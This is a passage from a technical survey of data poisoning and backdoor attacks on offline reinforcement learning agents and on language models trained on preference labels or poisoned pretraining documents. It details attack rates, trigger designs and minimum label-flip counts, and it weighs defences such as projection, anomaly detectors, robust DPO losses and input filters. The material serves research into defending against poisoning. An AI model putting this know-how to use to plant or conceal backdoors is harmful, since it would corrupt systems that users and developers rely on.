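An offline learner favours actions that the dataset links to high rewards. An attacker who can edit the dataset can include records in which the trigger is visible, the action is harmful and the reward is falsely high. The agent still learns the normal task from the other records, but it also learns to take the harmful action when the trigger appears. Staying close to the data gives no protection, because the harmful action is the one recorded when the trigger is present.

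Anyone who maintains or republishes a public dataset could plant a backdoor in it. They wouldn't need access to the training process or the environment, or need to know which learning algorithm others will use.

### What the BAFFLE experiments found

Gong and colleagues tested nine offline learners on hopper, halfcheetah, walker2d and a lane-keeping task in a driving simulator. They altered 10 per cent of the records. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed only 3.4 per cent worse on average than agents trained on clean data. The researchers then showed the trigger once per episode, for 20 consecutive steps. A full episode lasts 1,000 steps for the robots and about 200 for the car. The table gives returns with and without the trigger for three of the learners.

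| Task | Behaviour cloning | CQL | IQL | Average loss, nine learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,544 → 699 | 3,075 → 1,951 | 3,570 → 858 | 63.2% |
| Halfcheetah | 4,174 → 2,296 | 4,700 → 1,710 | 4,451 → 1,586 | 53.9% |
| Walker2d | 835 → 303 | 3,507 → 1,656 | 1,629 → 724 | 64.7% |
| Driving | 400 → 207 | 419 → 216 | 420 → 379 | 47.4% |

The percentages are on a scale where zero is the return of a deliberately bad agent. Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the nine learners is immune, but the average loss on the driving task overstates the harm because five of the learners had hardly learned to drive. Those five earned less than 50 even without the trigger, compared with 440 for the best clean agent. The other four lost 34 per cent on average, and IQL lost only 9 per cent.

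The same triggers had little effect on agents trained on clean data, so the backdoor caused the losses, not the disturbance to the observations. Twenty single-step triggers spread over a hopper episode reduced the return by 28.3 per cent, less than half the loss from 20 consecutive steps, probably because the robot can recover more easily from one bad action than from a run of them.

Fine-tuning on clean data, a common remedy, hardly helped. It changed returns when the trigger was present by 3.4, 8.1, −0.9 and 1.2 per cent in the four tasks. A likely reason is that clean records never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the planted association. The fine-tuning was also only a tenth as long as the original training, and a longer run might have helped more.

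Gong and colleagues also tried three detection methods developed for image classifiers. Two, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for records that produce unusual activity inside the trained network. In the hopper task, only about 10 per cent of the records they flagged were poisoned. If the tested records contained the same share of poison as the dataset, flagging records at random would have done equally well. In the driving task, activation clustering found every poisoned record without a false alarm when the learner was CQL, but none with three other learners. The third method, Neural Cleanse, is designed to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network. It identified only two of the 36 poisoned agents.

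Altering 10 per cent of the records is also far more than voting certificates can cover. Newer attacks on offline datasets include *CS-GBA* (2026) and *UBA-ORL* (2026), which bases its trigger design on the findings of Gong and colleagues.

### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

If the false records can't be found in the dataset, a defender can still try to remove the trigger from the deployed agent's observations. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a user who has downloaded a finished policy and can't afford to retrain it. The user can, however, run it for a while in an environment that is certain to contain no triggers, such as a closed test track. The method has five steps:

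1. Run the policy for $n$ clean episodes and take one observation $s_j$ from each.
2. Subtract the average observation, then compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j s_j^\top$.
3. Find its eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of observations, and its eigenvalue measures how much clean observations vary along it.
4. Keep the $d$ directions with the largest eigenvalues. Together they form the safe subspace.
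5. In use, replace each observation $s$ with its projection $\sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^\top s$ and pass that to the unchanged policy.

One of their tests used the Atari game Boxing, with an agent that reads 32 bytes of the game's memory. One byte is always 0 in clean play, and the trigger sets it to 255. Clean observations never vary in that direction, so the projection discards the change and the policy reads 0 again.

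Bharti and colleagues prove a guarantee for triggers that lie entirely in the discarded directions. Let $V^*$ be the best possible value and $V_{\text{proj}}$ the value of the policy with projected observations while an attacker is using the trigger. If the policy is optimal without the trigger, then with high probability

$$V^* - V_{\text{proj}} \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i} \;+\; \varepsilon.$$

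$L$ limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change with the observation. The first term is the loss from discarding some normal variation, and collecting more clean observations does not remove it. The second, $\varepsilon$, is the error from estimating the subspace. The number of clean observations needed to keep this error small is proportional to $D/\big((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\big)$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates in an observation. It also grows when there is no clear gap between the eigenvalues of the directions to keep and those of the directions to discard.

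Like other bounds of this kind, this one is pessimistic. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ no value can exceed 100. If $L = 1$, the first term stays below 100 only when the discarded variance totals less than 0.0001. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ is 100 million. In the experiments, far fewer observations restored the agent's normal performance, at most 24 for Boxing and 36,864 for Breakout.

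The Breakout agent's input is four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 coordinates, and the best safe subspace had about 20,000 dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions discarded useful information, and keeping more let the trigger through. Estimating a subspace of that size requires at least that many clean observations, because $n$ observations span at most $n$ dimensions.

### Triggers that resemble normal input

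The guarantee depends on the trigger lying outside the safe subspace, and an attacker has no reason to put it there. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, replaced the white square that Bharti and colleagues had used in Breakout with a missing brick in the wall. The game's rules make that gap practically impossible, but it looks like an ordinary part of the picture. Projection had removed the white square, but it left the missing brick in place, and the agent's score did not recover. Projection also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

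Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured how the position of the trigger affects the defence. Their agents control mobile phone networks, and each observation has 160 coordinates, of which the projection keeps 20 dimensions. If $\Delta$ is the change that the trigger makes to an observation, the share of its size outside the safe subspace is

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \text{Proj}_{\perp}\,\Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

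where $\text{Proj}_\perp$ keeps only the discarded directions. When the experimenters confined the triggers to those directions, projection recovered all of the lost return under four kinds of attack. That result mostly confirms the algebra, because the projection removes exactly the directions to which they had confined the triggers. They then let the triggers alter the measurements that the controller relies on:

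| Attack | Share outside the safe subspace | Lost return recovered by projection |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an observation and rebuilds it. One trained on clean observations recovered between 95 and 100 per cent in all four cases. It could remove the trigger by using relations between normal measurements that a flat subspace cannot represent.

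Both versions need clean observations. When Uddin and colleagues estimated the subspace from data in which 10 per cent of the observations contained triggers, recovery under the BadRL attack fell from 99.9 per cent to 0. The trigger's direction had become part of the safe subspace, so corrupted data had again shifted the defence's reference point. Under Q-Incept, however, recovery rose from 0 to 33 per cent. Even so, a user who has only a dataset poisoned at the rate in the BAFFLE experiments may not be able to get clean observations from it.

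### Watching the agent for signs of a trigger

A trigger that looks normal may still produce unusual activity inside the policy network. Vyas and colleagues recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes in a small grid world. Their detector counts the neurons whose activity is above the 98th percentile or below the 2nd percentile of their normal range, and raises an alarm when the count passes a threshold. The best version caught 92 per cent of the episodes with triggers and gave false alarms in 3 per cent of the others.

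This setting was the best of 720 combinations of percentiles and thresholds, chosen using episodes that contained the trigger. A real defender would not have such episodes, so might choose a worse setting. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, about 97 per cent of the alarms would be false.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) does not require access to the network. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, to the states and actions of 20,000 clean episodes. It flags a step as suspicious when the uncertainty about the current state and action is high. The Gaussian process needs whole episodes, so the method completes the unfinished episode with endings from stored clean ones and averages the results, leaving out the extremes.

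Across seven games, the detector scored a triggered step higher than a normal one about 86 per cent of the time. Against a recent attack on the game Pong, it caught 75 per cent of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of normal ones, which would be about 20 false alarms in a 200-step episode. The detector performed much worse when the experimenters added strong random noise to the observations, so an ordinary sensor fault could make a backdoor harder to notice.

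### Searching for the trigger in a simulator

After an alarm, the agent still needs a safe action. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to find one. Before deployment, a tree search tries sequences of inputs in the simulator, concentrating on those that most reduce the agent's reward, and the method stores the sequences that reliably make the agent fail. In two-player games, these inputs are the opponent's moves. During use, when the opponent's move is close to a stored one, the program simulates several alternative actions a few steps ahead and takes the one with the highest return, leaving the policy itself unchanged.

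In a race between two simulated humanoids, the search found a working trigger in 99.7 per cent of runs. An older method, *PolicyCleanse* (2022), found one in 60.9 per cent with the same number of episodes. *PolicyCleanse* trains an opponent to look for triggers, then retrains the agent on the suspected triggers it finds. Unlike fine-tuning on clean data alone, this retraining includes these triggers, so it can teach the agent to respond better to them.

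Replanning raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent, compared with 39.7 per cent for PolicyCleanse, which retrains the agent. With four-legged robots, PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3 per cent compared with 31.3 per cent for replanning. Replanning each action in these races takes about 2,000 simulated steps, which could be too slow for a real robot.

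On Breakout, a visible patch used as the trigger lowered the agent's score from 22.9 to 16.3. Projection raised it to 21.5 and replanning to 20.5. Because projection alters every observation, it also lowered the score without the trigger, to 21.5, while replanning left normal play unchanged. Retraining with Neural Cleanse reduced the score under attack to 6.5, compared with 16.3 for the undefended agent.

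### When a test-time defence can help

All of these methods need resources outside the poisoned dataset, and an offline learner may have none of them. Projection, PolicyGuard and the activation detector need episodes from a clean environment, and replanning needs a simulator that is accurate over a few steps.

The defence must also be able to recognise the trigger, and projection can do so only from the observation itself. The missing brick escaped projection because it resembled the rest of the wall, but it might still have been detectable in the network's activity. The robot triggers in the BAFFLE experiments used readings within the normal range, so projection might miss them. A method that checks whether the readings are consistent with one another could do better.

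Finally, the policy must perform well when the trigger is absent. Guo and Huang assume this when they define a backdoored agent as one that follows a well-trained policy until the trigger appears and a failing one afterwards. Under this definition, cleaning the input returns the agent to good behaviour.

Ordinary corruption does not meet this last condition. The guarantee of Bharti and colleagues assumes that the policy is optimal without the trigger. If corrupted data have made the policy worse, the bound grows by the full amount lost in training, because projection leaves true observations almost unchanged and the policy keeps choosing the same poor actions. A detector would not help either, because it learns what is normal from the policy's own episodes and so would classify consistently poor behaviour as normal.

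Poisoning can plant a backdoor and also lower the agent's performance when the trigger is absent. Gong and colleagues found that performance without the trigger fell further when they poisoned more than 10 per cent of the records. Even a perfect trigger filter would restore such an agent only to this reduced level.

Replanning is less restricted, because a good simulator can improve a policy whatever is wrong with it. The replanned humanoid won 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.0 per cent for an agent with no backdoor. Replanning at every step might therefore also help an agent damaged by ordinary corruption. But the improvement would come from new information in the simulator, and anyone with a simulator that good could also use it to train a better policy.

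### Adversarial training on poisoned images

Image-classifier research from 2021 and 2022 offers some evidence on whether a test-time defence can also protect training. Adversarial training, the classifier counterpart of smoothing, finds the small change to each training image that most increases the error, then trains the network on the changed image. It was designed to resist disturbed images at test time. It could also counter poison that consists of small changes to the training images, because it keeps the network from relying on patterns that small.

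*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) describes adversarial training as an effective counter to small, bounded changes to the training data, with accuracy close to that of training on clean data. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method by creating poisoned examples during training and adding them to the batches. This version resisted targeted poisoning and backdoors, including attacks designed with the defence in mind, and lost less performance than ordinary adversarial training.

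The type of change used in training also matters. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that training with spatial changes to the images gave notable protection against the common small-patch triggers. They combined several types of change to cover other backdoors.

Other results are less favourable. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), adversarial training improved the accuracy of networks trained on poisoned images but did not restore it to the level reached by training on clean images. Even on clean data, the defence lowered the accuracy of one standard network from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) constructs poison specifically to make adversarial training fail.

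The size of the protected region explains much of the disagreement. A larger region covers stronger poison but forces the network to ignore more of the detail that distinguishes one image from another. Smoothing an offline agent has a similar trade-off. A radius large enough to cover a trigger that shifts a sensor reading by half a standard deviation could stop a robot from reacting to real changes in its posture.

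## Corrupted preference data in language model training

Developers of language models often collect preferences instead of rewards. Annotators mark the better of two answers to a prompt, and the model learns from their choices. Training on a fixed set of such comparisons is a form of offline reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and there is usually no next state to corrupt. The typical corrupted record has a flipped label, which marks the worse answer as better.

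### From paired answers to a policy

The standard description of the annotators' choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and only the difference between two rewards affects the choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2.2 means annotators pick the first answer 90 per cent of the time.

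*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes two ways to train a policy from these labels. In the first, developers fit a reward model, a network that predicts $r$, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty with weight $\beta$ keeps the language model close to a reference model. The language model generates new answers during this training, but only the reward model scores them, so errors in the labels still affect the policy.

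The other way, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no reward model. Under the same penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and minimises

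$$L(y_w, y_l) = -\log \sigma(g), \qquad g = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the answer with the better label and $y_l$ is the other one.

### What flipped labels do to a learned preference

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 90 per cent of the time, so the true reward difference is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. The table shows what a learner with plenty of data would infer if some labels flipped at random. The last column is calculated with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

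| Labels flipped | Labels favouring A | Learned reward difference | Odds of A against B in the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 9.0 to 1 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 | 0.7 to 1 |

Random flips shrink the difference but reverse it only when they affect more than half of the labels. Flips concentrated on one kind of question can reverse the difference for that question with far fewer. If only 20 of 10,000 pairs concern one kind of question and 18 of them favour A, flipping nine of those 18 labels, or 0.09 per cent of the dataset, leaves A behind by 9 to 11. A neural network shares what it learns between questions, so the remaining labels could offset the change, or the change could spread to other questions.

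*SAFER* (2025) tested targeted label flips on reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, changing 0.5 to 5 per cent of the labels. The models became substantially worse at judging safety but kept their scores for ordinary chat. A developer who checked only general answer quality could therefore miss the damage.

### Corruption-robust learning from human feedback

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) is the main theoretical treatment of corrupted preference data. It uses the linear model and the adversary of Zhang and colleagues, with $d$ features and episodes of $H$ steps. But each of the $N$ records holds two trajectories and a label, and the adversary may rewrite the trajectories and the labels.

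The algorithm first estimates the rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood, which alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the $(1-\epsilon)N$ records that the current reward estimate explains best.
2. Refit the estimate to those records by logistic regression.

It stops when the fit barely improves. False trajectories could mislead this procedure, so the algorithm rescales the features and filters out outliers beforehand.

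Suppose 1,000 labels compare the same two answers, with 900 favouring A and 100 favouring B, and an adversary flips ten of A's labels. The count becomes 890 to 110, and the estimated difference falls from 2.20 to 2.09. Dropping the ten worst-fitting labels, all of which favour B, raises it to 2.19. On clean data, the same trimming would overstate the difference at 2.30. With $\epsilon$ set to 10 per cent, trimming the clean data would delete all 100 labels for B, even though they reflect genuine disagreement among annotators.

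The second stage passes the estimated rewards to a corruption-robust offline learner, such as R-LSVI. If coverage is weak, a single reward estimate is not reliable enough, so the algorithm keeps every estimate that fits the data almost as well as the best one and searches for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them.

Because preference labels only compare answers, coverage here also requires pairs whose answers differ in each relevant quality. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, even unlimited labels can't show how much people value politeness. Mandal and colleagues give three bounds on the loss when data is plentiful. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and its last two columns show only the part that depends on the corruption rate.

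| Coverage | Order of the bound | Factor at $\epsilon$ = 1% | Factor at $\epsilon$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data vary by at least $\xi$ in every direction | $\frac{H^3+\sqrt{Hd}}{\xi}\,\epsilon\, e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}}$ | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| The data cover a comparison policy, with relative condition number $\alpha$ | $H^2 d\sqrt{\alpha\epsilon} + H^{5/4}d^{3/4}(\alpha\epsilon)^{1/4}$ | 0.32 (from the fourth root) | 0.1 |
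| The data cover the best policy's average features, with coverage ratio $\nu$ | $\nu H^2 d^{3/2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The first bound is nearly proportional to $\epsilon$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, but at a corruption rate of 1 per cent its factor is hardly smaller than the square root in the third. The first bound also hides a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the features. The second bound has a fourth root because R-LSVI returns only values, and the algorithm has to estimate from them the direction in which to adjust the rewards. For the third bound, Mandal and colleagues built an offline learner that returns this direction directly.

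They tested the approach only in preliminary simulations of a large grid world, and leave language models to future work.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Language model developers can instead change the DPO loss. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every label flips at random with the same known probability $\epsilon$, below one half. Their robust DPO minimises

$$\hat L(y_w,y_l) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \epsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

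The subtraction cancels the effect of the flips on average. Suppose the policy gives the truly better answer a 90 per cent chance of winning. The ordinary loss is then 0.11 with the correct label and 2.30 with the flipped one. With a flip rate of $\epsilon = 0.3$, the robust loss is −1.54 with the correct label and 3.95 with the flipped one. The average of these two values, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, is about 0.11, which is the ordinary loss on clean data.

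However, the individual values vary much more, so the learner needs more data. The error bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the flip rate, and the required number of labels grows by the square of that factor. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, the learner needs 25 times as many labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT2-large, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, with the labels flipped at random in 40 per cent of them. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88. The random flips exactly matched the assumption behind robust DPO's loss, but real annotators' errors may not. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the flip probability differ from pair to pair, as it would if annotators made more mistakes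 on close comparisons.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that a badly mislabelled pair keeps some influence under robust DPO and several similar losses. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight in the update is $\sigma(-g)$, which approaches 1 as the model gives the labelled winner a lower probability. The paper's Hölder-DPO loss multiplies this weight by $\sigma(g)^\gamma$, usually with $\gamma = 2$. If the model gives the labelled winner only a 5 per cent chance, $\sigma(g)$ is 0.05 and the weight falls from 0.95 to 0.002. The Gaussian weights in the Robust Decision Transformer work similarly, and both methods can also suppress correct labels that the model predicts poorly.

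Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the test data. Each figure is the share of comparisons a model won.

| Loss | Model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

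Robust DPO's large gain on film reviews did not carry over to this task.

Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong. Its estimate was about 25 per cent for a widely used set of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, with no labels artificially flipped. That figure is uncertain because the estimate depends on $\gamma$. On film reviews with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, it was 24 per cent at $\gamma = 2$ and 41 per cent at $\gamma = 6$. In many of the suspect pairs in Anthropic's data, both answers provided information in response to a harmful request, so reversing the label would not have taught a model to refuse. Removing the suspect pairs still improved the results of every loss that Fujisawa and colleagues tested.

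### How few changed labels are enough

An attacker may want a particular policy, not just a worse one. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study how many flips this takes when the policy is log-linear, meaning that training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. In that case, one flipped label shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by a fixed vector of length at most $2\beta$. To make training settle on the target policy, the flips must together cancel the clean loss's gradient at that policy, $g^\dagger$. The attacker therefore needs at least

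$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \eta}{2\beta}$$

flips, where $\eta$ is the permitted error. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gradient of length 2 and no permitted error, the minimum is ten. DPO's loss is a sum over pairs in this analysis, so doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles both the gradient and the minimum number of flips.

The true number can be much higher, because the shifts may point in different directions. No set of $K$ flips can succeed if

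$$(\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \eta)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big),$$

where $B$ is the largest shift from a single flip and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely any two shifts align. With $B = 0.2$, 100 flips can cancel a gradient of length 20 if all the shifts align, but at most 9.1 if $\mu = 0.2$, and only 2 if $\mu = 0$.

In tests on real preference data, Yang, Xu and Lai reached their targets by flipping 7 of 50 labels (14 per cent) in one case and 10 of 401 (2.5 per cent) in another. They had constructed each target from a set of flips of that size, so it was reachable with that many flips. The tests do not show how many flips an attacker would need to reach a target chosen because it is harmful, or to attack a full language model, where the effect of a flip changes during training.

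*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested an attack with a trigger on full language models. After DPO training with 10 per cent of the preference pairs poisoned, the models expressed unrequested negative opinions about AI when a prompt touched on the subject. They favoured the poisoned answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but produced such answers less reliably on new prompts.

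The same group also developed a defence, described in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). Before training, they calculate how much flipping each label could shift the gradient. The size of this shift is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label. They then drop the $K$ pairs with the largest possible shifts, or give them less weight. Mandal and colleagues instead drop the records that fit worst.

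The main test used 160,000 pairs, 30 per cent of them flipped, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a policy trained on clean labels. When the flipped pairs were exactly those the defence removes, dropping them reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against flips aimed at a target policy, the benefit was small. Dropping pairs and adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. The guarantee requires $K$ to be at least the true number of flips. When there are few flips, the defence can do more harm than good.

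### Poisoned documents in pretraining

Preference training comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, many of them from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to test whether attacking a larger model during pretraining takes more poisoned documents. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

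The number of poisoned documents needed did not grow with model size. At every size, 250 were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

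This seems to conflict with the analysis of label flips, where the minimum grows with the dataset. The trigger probably explains the difference. Clean documents almost never contain it, so they do not counteract the planted behaviour, whereas clean labels on ordinary comparisons directly oppose the flipped ones.

Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, or whether implanting more complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents.

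### What deployment filters can catch

Many deployed models have an input filter that checks the prompt and an output filter that checks the finished answer. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines the output filter as a rule that accepts or rejects each answer. Neither filter changes the preferences the model has learned.

Filters can stop many harmful requests. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a language model without a filter answered 349 of 520 harmful prompts from one test set and 178 of 200 from another. An input filter called Jev blocked 517 of the 520 and 181 of the 200, along with 24 harmless prompts. The filter classifies prompts without using the model, so it should block the same prompts even if the model had learned from flipped labels to answer them. The 19 harmful prompts it missed in the second set are a greater concern, because only an output filter or the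 model's own refusal could then prevent a harmful answer, and flipped labels can make the model less likely to refuse.

Most preference labels, however, compare acceptable answers. In the earlier example, flipping 30 per cent of the labels raises the share of answer B from 10 to 34 per cent. An output filter that only accepts or rejects answers can block B if it breaks a rule, although the user still does not receive A. The filter will usually let B through if it is just less accurate, more flattering or one-sided. A filter trained on the same corrupted labels could also repeat the model's errors.

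No known study from 2025 or 2026 measures how much of this ordinary damage filters undo. A direct test would train one model on clean labels and another on flipped ones, put the same filters around both, and have independent judges compare the answers.

For backdoors, a filter can check prompts for the trigger instead. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) develops a method for detecting prompts that contain triggers, including those planted during preference training, without access to the model's internals. An older method, ONION, removes words that look out of place, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). But *ConfGuard* (2025) describes attacks that use common words as triggers to spread propaganda or misinformation. Ordinary users then set off the behaviour without knowing it, and their prompts contain no unusual word to remove.
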